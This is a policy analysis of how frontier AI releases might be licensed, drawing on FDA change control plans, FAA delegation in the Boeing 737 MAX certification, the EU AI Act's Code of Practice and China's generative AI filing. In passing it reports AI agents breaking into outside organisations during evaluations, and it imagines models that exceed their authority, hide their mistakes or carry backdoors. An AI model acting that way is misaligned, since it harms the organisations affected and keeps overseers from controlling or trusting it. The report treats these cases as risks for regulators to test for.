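The answer depends on the kind of change, and a licence could treat each kind differently. A safety patch closes a known gap, for example by blocking a new way of tricking a model into helping with a cyberattack. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually to improve particular skills or behaviour. Training a new model starts again from pretraining.

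| Change | Can the developer describe it in advance? | Possible licensing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety patch | Usually, as a category | Release immediately and report the test results |
| Fine-tuning | Yes, within agreed limits | Release if the model passes tests set in advance |
| Newly trained model | No | New review |

Developers can't predict which weakness somebody will find next, but they can describe the kinds of repair they will make. A plan could let a developer tighten its filters or withdraw a tool at any time, provided the developer checks that the model still works for legitimate users. The developer shouldn't have to wait for a regulator, since delay would leave the weakness open. The rule should be stricter for repairs that retrain the model, since retraining can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. A developer could block the attack with a filter first and then treat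 the retraining as fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is the closest match to the Fibresolve update. A developer could name the starting model, cap the amount of further training, and agree on tests of whether the model has dangerous skills and stays within its authority. A version that passed could go on sale without a new application. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such tests can catch real problems. Under a change control plan, the developer would have to hold back a model that failed.

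But no two numbers could describe most of what a regulator needs to know about a general-purpose model, as they can for a diagnostic program. Fine-tuning that improves a model's ability to write code may also make it better at breaking into computers, or more likely to take shortcuts, so the tests would have to cover much more than the skill the developer set out to improve. The cap on training also matters, because enough fine-tuning can in effect produce a new model.

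The wording of the list matters too. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can change a high-risk system, such as some medical AI, without a new assessment if it defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. If a frontier developer could write "improve reasoning and coding" in its plan, almost any release would count as a planned change.

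A newly trained model is much harder to fit into a plan. The developer can describe its size, its data and the skills it hopes for, but finds out what the model can do only after training it. The developer and the regulator could still agree on the tests beforehand, which would stop either side from changing the pass mark after seeing the results. But tests chosen for the current model may miss dangers in the next one. A plan written for a chatbot might include no test of whether its successor can work unsupervised for a day and hide its mistakes. If the regulator let the developer choose new tests later, it would again be relying on the company's judgement, as it would have under Pre-Cert.

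An exception for smaller models is reasonable. A plan for Astra could also cover the cheaper models in its family, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, if they scored lower than Astra on every dangerous skill and no worse on behaviour.

Developers would have a strong incentive to describe a new model as a fine-tuned version of an old one. Version numbers wouldn't settle the question, since companies choose them for marketing. A regulator would need the training records and clear triggers for a new review, such as a new pretraining run or further training beyond the cap.

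The review of a new flagship model could still be shorter than a review from scratch. The FDA suggested in its final report on Pre-Cert that an appraisal of a company could cover what its products have in common, so reviewers could concentrate on clinical performance and cybersecurity. An AI regulator could similarly inspect a developer's security and testing methods once a year, and use the weeks before a release to review what the new model can do and how it behaves.

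## Boeing and the delegation of aircraft certification

Aircraft manufacturers have more freedom than medical software companies with change control plans, which run tests that the FDA has agreed to in advance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of the manufacturers' employees decide, on its behalf, whether a design meets federal safety rules. Boeing's employees did most of this work for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, less than five months apart, killing 346 people in total.

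### Which decisions the FAA delegates

An airliner needs approval for its design, its production and each finished aircraft.

| Certificate | What it confirms |
|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design meets the safety rules |
| Amended type certificate | A changed version of an approved design meets the rules |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer can reliably build aircraft that match the approved design |
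| Airworthiness certificate | A finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly |

The FAA delegates part of this work through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which dates from 2005. An approved manufacturer sets up a unit of employees, called authorised representatives, who act for the agency. The manufacturer's other engineers send the unit their test results and calculations, and the representatives judge whether these show that the aircraft complies. The FAA decides which functions to delegate and audits the unit's work. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company", but Boeing hires and pays its members.

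### A 2017 aircraft on a 1967 approval

Boeing applied for an amended type certificate for the 737 MAX in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office that audits the FAA. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative of that aircraft. An amended certificate lets a manufacturer focus on what it has changed and rely on the earlier approval for much of the rest. This is sensible when the old parts have flown safely for decades, because retesting them all would take time that engineers could spend on the new ones.

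But somebody has to decide which changes are important. The FAA relied on the manufacturer to do this, according to a later inspector general's audit described in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). Boeing did not identify the MAX's new flight-control software as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it.

A derivative can also avoid some newer requirements. Airliners newly certified since 1982 have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots prioritize them. The FAA let Boeing leave it out of the MAX after the company argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) suggests that the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

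### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they sit in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moves the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air is too steep. The aircraft has two sensors that measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the angle was not too steep.

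The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, describes several occasions when people at Boeing knew something important about MCAS that the right people at the FAA did not.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew about the test told the agency |
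| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan, and the committee has no evidence that the agency heard about it |
| March 2016 | Managers gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed | The agency's test pilots knew by that summer, but key certification staff did not understand the change |
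| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the agency |

Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to such a failure within four seconds. Boeing's own test was a strong sign that this was too optimistic, but the committee accepts that no rule required the company to share the result. According to Gates, the safety assessment Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

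Boeing had intended MCAS for extreme manoeuvres, but a March 2016 redesign allowed it to activate at lower speeds in normal flight too. Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

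The FAA shares the blame for this. Its test pilots knew that MCAS had changed, and Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to other staff but played down its significance. According to a Courthouse News report on the inspector general's 2020 timeline, people involved in flight testing knew about changes that certification engineers did not know about. The agency had no reliable way of getting this information to the people who needed it.

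### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

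The FAA's engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after this crash, and they began questioning Boeing about it in detail only in January 2019. They then concluded in a report that an independent reviewer could not have worked out from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS operated. FAA managers were still reviewing the report on 10 March, when MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

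The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists four design changes the agency required, including new flight-control software to prevent erroneous MCAS activation.

Some commentators blamed the airlines' maintenance and pilots. Poor maintenance may well have contributed, since the FAA later revoked the certificate of the repair company that had refurbished the faulty Lion Air sensor. But a safe design should not depend on a third pilot being in the cockpit when a sensor fails.

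### Why five years of certification missed the fault

The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA and Boeing had both followed the established certification process. It attributes the problems to that process, including poor guidance on adding new technology to old aircraft. Nearly a year passed between the redesign of MCAS and the certificate. That should have been enough time to examine one piece of software, so more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask about MCAS.

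The FAA also had few people to oversee Boeing's work. Its Boeing oversight office had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, while Boeing's ODA unit had 1,500 people, or 60 for each of those 25. Gates adds that the office's engineers worked in a culture driven by certification schedules, so they had reasons not to delay certification even when they had doubts.

Boeing's representatives were under pressure too. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, so the shares among all representatives could be lower. Even so, the pressure mattered because the FAA relied on these employees to report problems that could cost Boeing money.

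More FAA staff would not have solved everything. The House committee also describes FAA managers overruling their technical experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for the 787 airliner. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 43% of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% did not believe the agency would address safety concerns.

### The case for delegation

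The best argument for delegation is that the FAA could not do the work itself. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the agency's certification engineers at about 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 to 45,000. These figures are rough, but the FAA would need about ten times as many certification engineers to match even a tenth of Boeing's engineers. Boeing's engineers also know their own aircraft better than an outsider could. If the FAA made every finding itself, its specialists would spend much of their time on routine parts and have less time for systems like MCAS.

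Commercial flying also became very safe while manufacturers' employees were doing much of the certification work. The inspector general, one of the programme's main critics, says the FAA has historically maintained an excellent safety record. This shows that delegation is compatible with safe flying, but not that delegation caused it, because better pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and accident investigation all contributed. The record is also weaker evidence about new designs than about aircraft that have been in service for years, because airlines and regulators have had time to find the older designs' faults.

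Delegation is probably unavoidable for something as complicated as an airliner. In the MAX's case, the FAA delegated judgements about a new system before it understood what the system did.

### Reforms since 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The law also lets the FAA impose larger penalties on companies that put undue pressure on ODA staff, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Around the same time, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million, a small sum for a company of its size, to settle two cases over alleged pressure of this kind.

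The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. Some interviewees, including members of ODA units, doubted that Boeing's system for reporting safety problems would protect them from retaliation (FAA). FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing.

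In February 2021 the inspector general recommended that the FAA update its rule on derivative aircraft to deal with new technology and exceptions. The FAA agreed, but the recommendation was still open in June 2026.

### The door plug and Boeing's authority today

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing's workers had removed it during production and had not put back the bolts that held it in place. This was a manufacturing error, so a better design review would not have caught it.

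The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, but its own inspectors, who had signed every one since, hadn't caught the problem either. Interior panels cover many of the important parts of a finished aircraft, so the FAA needed to watch the assembly work. An October 2024 audit found that it lacked an effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*. The same audit found that 15 of 34 allegations of undue pressure on Boeing's ODA staff had gone unresolved for more than a year, a delay that may discourage employees from reporting other problems (Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024)).

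The FAA has since returned the final sign-off to Boeing in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA reported "comparable production quality findings" from both, and Boeing resumed issuing all of these certificates on 20 July 2026. The comparison was a good idea because it tested Boeing's inspectors against the agency's on similar aircraft. But it could not reveal defects that both missed, and the FAA's announcement includes no numbers.

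An earlier attempt had much less evidence to support it. View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to restore Boeing's authority in August 2023 without objective criteria and based their 787 decision on just three inspections.

The FAA now does more of the design review itself. On 3 August 2026 it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, after "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026). FAA staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots respond to the aircraft. Closer scrutiny explains only part of the extra time, because Boeing also had to change the design, including the engines' anti-ice system.

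### What safe delegation requires

Employees who act for a regulator need a way to reach it without going through their managers. Boeing's representatives raised some of the right concerns about MCAS, but they did so inside the company. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to let model testers report directly to the regulator and to protect them if the company objects. AI staff often own shares in their employer, so they may have more to lose from a delayed release than Boeing's engineers did. An outside auditor paid by the developer would face a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

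Developers must also tell the regulator about changes made after a safety assessment, and the people who relied on that assessment must review it again. A developer might test a model for dangerous skills and then train it further or give it a new tool in the last weeks before release. A rule that required notice only of "significant" changes would repeat the FAA's mistake if the developer decided which ones were significant. It would be safer to require notice of every change to the tested version and let the regulator decide which tests to repeat.

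The regulator must be able to repeat the most important tests itself. The FAA needed a simulator, some ordinary airline pilots, and someone who thought to simulate a faulty sensor to discover that pilots might take longer than four seconds to respond to MCAS. It didn't need 1,500 engineers for that. An AI regulator could repeat tests on an exact copy of the model, but it would need access to the final version, both with and without its safeguards.

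An AI regulator would have an advantage over the FAA because copies of a model are identical, whereas each aircraft can leave the factory with a different defect. There would therefore be little need for anything like an airworthiness certificate, which is issued for each aircraft. For the same reason, Boeing's good results since 2025 are weak evidence for letting AI developers certify their own models. Those results concern whether finished aircraft match an approved design, while an AI regulator would be delegating the harder judgement of whether the design is safe.

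## The EU's rules for successive versions of a general-purpose model

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a frontier model assesses its own model, reports the results to the European Commission (the EU's executive) and can release the model without waiting for a reply. Nobody outside the company has to approve a release, so review times don't conflict with release dates. By contrast, the Boeing 737 MAX needed a certificate from the FAA, even though Boeing's employees did most of the certification work.

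### Duties without a permit

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Developers must evaluate these models, mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the EU's detailed guidance on these duties goes far beyond current industry practice.

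The law presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the guidance say they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years, and want the Commission to update it.

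A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. The European Commission's *Article 52* also says that the developer can argue against the classification, and that the Commission can designate models itself. The deadline can fall before training ends. According to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, developers allocate computing power well in advance and so can tell early whether a model will qualify. The Commission may therefore know about a model months before its release, but the notification doesn't start a review that the developer has to wait for.

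### The framework and the model report

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details one way for developers to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A developer that signs the Code must write a safety and security framework explaining how it assesses risks and how much risk it will accept. It must approve the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office would therefore receive a new entrant's framework at least a week before that developer's first release. An established developer can keep using its framework, but must reassess it at least every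 12 months.

The framework covers much of what a regulator would examine before granting a developer licence. But the company doesn't need the AI Office to approve it, and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the Code, the company may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable by those criteria.

Each model also needs a model report, in which the developer must justify its decision to proceed and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also describes how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months. Unlike the FDA's change control plans, this description doesn't authorise the changes.

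Developers must give the AI Office the model report "by the time they place a model on the market". If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days after release, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office is therefore not guaranteed any time to review the report before release.

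The developer's own testing takes longer. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks, which is about four weeks, or 57% of a typical seven-week lead. The actual delay can be much shorter because testing can overlap with the last stages of development and the developer can reuse earlier assessments that still apply.

### Which releases need a new assessment

The Code treats versions of a model that differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as the same model, so Fable and Mythos would presumably count as one. GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper Sol and Luna may be separate models, but OpenAI could cover them in a single report if it couldn't explain its assessment of one without referring to the others.

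The Code doesn't specify how much extra training turns a version into a new model. This matters less than it would under a model-by-model licence, because a big enough change to an existing model also requires a full assessment. The developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. Possible causes include further training, new tools or more computing power that materially change what the model can do, as well as serious incidents and near misses. If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed version.

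For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed.

The last of these exceptions depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". The reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must know it in detail and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

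- the developer does "not reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario";
- its scores on relevant benchmarks "are all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model, although the developer may disregard minor increases that cause "no material increase in the systemic risk";
- there are "no known differences in the model's characteristics" that could foreseeably "result in a material increase in the systemic risk", and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

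A developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. If a model qualifies for a particular risk, the developer doesn't have to get independent evaluators to test it for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release. The developer still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and explain the comparison in its report.

The third condition covers changes in a model's behavior, whereas California's robotaxi rules can miss changes in how a car drives. The relevant characteristics include a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) as well as its capabilities. A model with the same capabilities as its predecessor but a greater tendency to exceed its authority should therefore fail the comparison.

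### A point release in July

Suppose a developer releases a flagship model on 1 March 2027, sends its report the same day, and plans a point release for 1 July. Its obligations for the July release depend on what has changed since March.

| Point release | Before 1 July | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Further training makes the model much better at hacking | Full assessment, with independent evaluators for cyber risk | Updated report, normally within five business days of the company's internal approval |
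| A smaller model meets all three conditions for every risk | Lighter assessment, without independent evaluators | Report explaining why the two models are similar |
| A minor fix leaves the original risk justification intact, in the developer's view | No new full assessment | Possibly nothing until 1 September |

In the first case, evaluators would have to start by 3 June to have 20 business days. If the new version was no better at biology, the developer could treat it as similarly safe for biological risk and use outside testers only for hacking. If the developer approved the updated report on 30 June, the AI Office might not see it until 7 July, or 28 July with the good-faith extension. Calling the release a new model would bring the ordinary deadline forward by only six days, to 1 July.

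In the third case, the flagship's six-month update would be due on 1 September. The developer could skip it if a more capable model was coming within a month. At the pace of OpenAI's Astra releases, few models would stay among a company's most capable long enough to need a six-month update. The rule is more useful when releases slow down but a developer keeps adding tools or training to the same model.

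### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. The Commission can therefore intervene early, but developers don't have to wait for an evaluation before every launch. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

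The Commission used the new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, though the Commission did not name them. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

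The Commission went further in public on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

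The break-ins happened during the companies' own evaluations, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent them. The Code has an advantage here because its duties also apply during development.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model under the Act, which is unsurprising after four months. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

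### Have EU rules delayed model releases?

Some developers have released models later in Europe than in the United States. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* measured how often this happened among 375 releases from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Such cases became less common over time, and there were none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

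Few of the delays kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked first on Epoch's index. The EU did once, when Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app there 71 days late, though European developers could build applications with the model from the start.

The researchers attribute 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as limited computing power or missing language support. The 68 cases apparently count the EU and UK separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to about 67. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially as it applies to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text models.

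The comparison with the UK suggests that enforcement matters as much as the wording of a law. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection rules, but the barriers were greater in the EU. GovAI links this difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. A licensing authority could cause similar delays if developers had to guess what evidence it wanted.

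GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This is only weak evidence that the Act doesn't cause delays, because its rules for general-purpose models applied for just ten months of the study period and could not be enforced during that time. The study's explanations for delays are also tentative, since companies don't always give reasons and may prefer to blame regulators when a product isn't ready. The study has not had formal peer review.

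Comparing Europe with the United States can show whether European customers waited longer than American ones, but it also can't show whether EU rules slowed releases worldwide. If a developer spent an extra month on testing to satisfy the Code and then released the model everywhere at once, the study would record no delay. GovAI also suggests that US national security controls may now be a greater obstacle to European access than regulation.

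### Who decides that a new version is similar enough?

Critics can object that the developer decides whether a change is serious enough for a new assessment, and whether a successor is similar enough to skip outside testing. The developer has a reason to decide in its own favour, because independent evaluators take time and may find problems. Boeing's handling of MCAS shows the danger of leaving such judgements to the company.

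The Code leaves developers room for generous judgements. It sets no specific limit on how large a "negligible" margin of error can be. If a model solves 60% of the tasks on a 200-task benchmark, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a real improvement of five points could look like chance. The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover such uncertainty, but developers choose its size. Minor increases could also add up over several releases if each version became the reference for the next. Requiring reference models to complete the full assessment should limit this, but the Code doesn't explicitly rule out a chain of comparisons.

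Defenders can reply that a developer has good reason not to stretch the comparison, because it must put its reasoning in writing and the Commission can check it. The AI Office can ask for more test samples, evaluate the model itself and restrict it if the comparison was wrong. Staff can report problems anonymously, and companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its developer. Developers must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

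This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary releases, because most point releases probably add little risk and reviewing them all would waste the Commission's scarce expertise. But the argument depends on the AI Office having enough people to check a useful sample. When the Code appeared, its drafting chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the full team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody free to track the frontier of AI development.

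The reply is much weaker for a model that could cause severe harm soon after release. A recall can stop further use of a model on the developer's servers, but it can't undo an attack or retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. And the AI Office may still be reading the report when the harm occurs.

The EU could reduce this risk without adding a licence. Developers could notify the AI Office 20 business days before release that they plan to rely on the "similarly safe" exception, and include the benchmark scores. The AI Office could then choose a few doubtful cases for outside testing. The notice period would delay some point releases, since a developer that skips outside evaluation may need less than four weeks for its own checks, but the others could go ahead without a decision from the Commission.

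## China's registration of generative AI services before launch

While a developer can release a frontier model in the EU without anyone's approval, a company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the public in China normally has to pass a provincial review and then a national one. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had done so, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Meanwhile, Chinese developers have kept replacing the models behind their services.

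### Which services need permission

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A company can train a model, test it and give it to its own staff without applying for registration.

The Measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The phrase comes from older internet rules and is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. Recommendation services of this kind, such as video feeds, have had to file their algorithms and assess their security since March 2022, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026). The 2022 rules let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts,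 but generative AI services must file before launch, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal article from August 2026.

China has two procedures: national filing for companies that offer their own model, and local registration for applications that directly call a model that has already been filed, usually through an API.

| | National filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | A company offering a model it trained | A company whose app calls a filed model |
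| Who decides | The provincial office, then CAC | The local office |
| Safety assessment report | Required | Not required |
| Completed by 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

When a company adapts a filed model, it isn't always clear whether the result counts as a new model. Mondaq explains that writing prompts or connecting the model to company documents doesn't normally create a new one, but substantial further training can. The public rules set no threshold for how much training that takes, so companies have to consider whether the model's weights changed, whether its abilities changed materially, and who controls it.

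### Two rounds of review

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for applicants, describes the national filing process. The company gets a form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own model, and submits a safety assessment report, its user agreement, its data labelling rules, its blocked keywords and its test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its extra content filters, which lets reviewers see how much of the model's good behaviour depends on the filters.

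The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company can revise its documents or adjust the model and try again. If it passes, the office sends the application to CAC, which repeats the document check and the model testing. A company that fails at this stage has to start the filing again.

The guide sets no deadline for either review. CAC's notices give the number of services that passed, but not how many applied, how many failed or how long they waited, so the average review time can't be calculated from them. Sabio (2026) warns foreign companies in a vendor's guide, *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, that filing can affect their launch schedule and even their model's architecture, but gives no number of days.

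The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, a rate of about 800 a year. At that rate, by Little's law, about 200 services would be under review at any time if the average review took three months, and about 400 if it took six.

### What the tests measure

A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 sets out how to assess a generative AI service. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), shows that the standard is meant to support filing and registration. Its code, GB/T, marks it as recommended, so a company that misses one of the thresholds below is not automatically breaking the law.

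| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people check for prohibited content | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers that software checks for prohibited content | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data that people check | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
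| Training data that software checks | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |

The company draws the first two samples from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which it must update monthly. The bank covers 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

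A company also can't pass by making its model refuse every political question, because the questions the model should answer must include at least 20 on each of several topics, including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

The 90% pass mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass even if it fails every question on some of them. The question bank needs only 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the others. In a bank of 2,000, a model could fail all 50 questions on three risks and still score 92.5%. The separate refusal tests might catch some of these failures, but they also use an average. A minimum score for each risk would be stricter without requiring more questions.

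The company must also check a sample from each source of training data, such as a website, before using it. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or unhealthy content, the company must not train on that source. The standard counts 29 of the 31 risks as illegal or unhealthy content, all except the two about unreliable answers.

### How far the tests reach dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks explicitly covers biological weapons, hacking, or a model exceeding its authority. Developers could still write questions about some of these under broader headings. For example, instructions for an attack might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security. Under the standard, developers should also check regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and audit the security of their code.

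The larger gap is that the tests assess only what a model writes in reply to a question, not what it can do when given a browser, a code editor and a target. A model could refuse every request for hacking advice in the tests and still break into a network for a customer who disguises the request as security work.

Chinese developers do measure such skills. The August 2026 entry in DeepSeek's public changelog, *更新日志*, reports that its V4-Pro model scored 83.3 on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The changelog presents this as one of several improvements in what the model can do for customers. The score would also be useful to a regulator worried about cyberattacks, but it doesn't affect whether a model meets the standard's pass marks.

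### How many services have passed

Filings have increased every year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for 2025, and the earlier figures can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| Period | National filings | Local registrations |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |
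| Total | 1,245 | 955 |

If filings continue at the 2026 pace, the year will end with about 600, a third more than in 2025. The pace has also increased during the year. CAC completed 48 filings in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October, although the first period included the Lunar New Year holiday. Local registrations have grown even faster, with more services completing the local procedure in the first ten months of 2026 than in all previous years combined.

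These figures count services, so they can't be compared directly with the 47 models a year that GovAI counted for four American developers. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the number of services doesn't equal the number of models or companies either. One developer may file several services, and many of those filed are probably far from the frontier.

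Some of the growth may come from enforcement. In April 2026 CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, with failure to file or register among its first targets. Mondaq reports that in the first phase the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. That total covers all violations, so it doesn't show how many services had failed to file. But unfiled services were probably common, since the authorities made them a priority, and a service that launches without filing avoids the wait.

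### What happens when DeepSeek upgrades a model

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, released new or upgraded models on 17 dates between May 2024 and August 2026, an average of 51 days apart. Two of the releases, V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, came within a week of each other.

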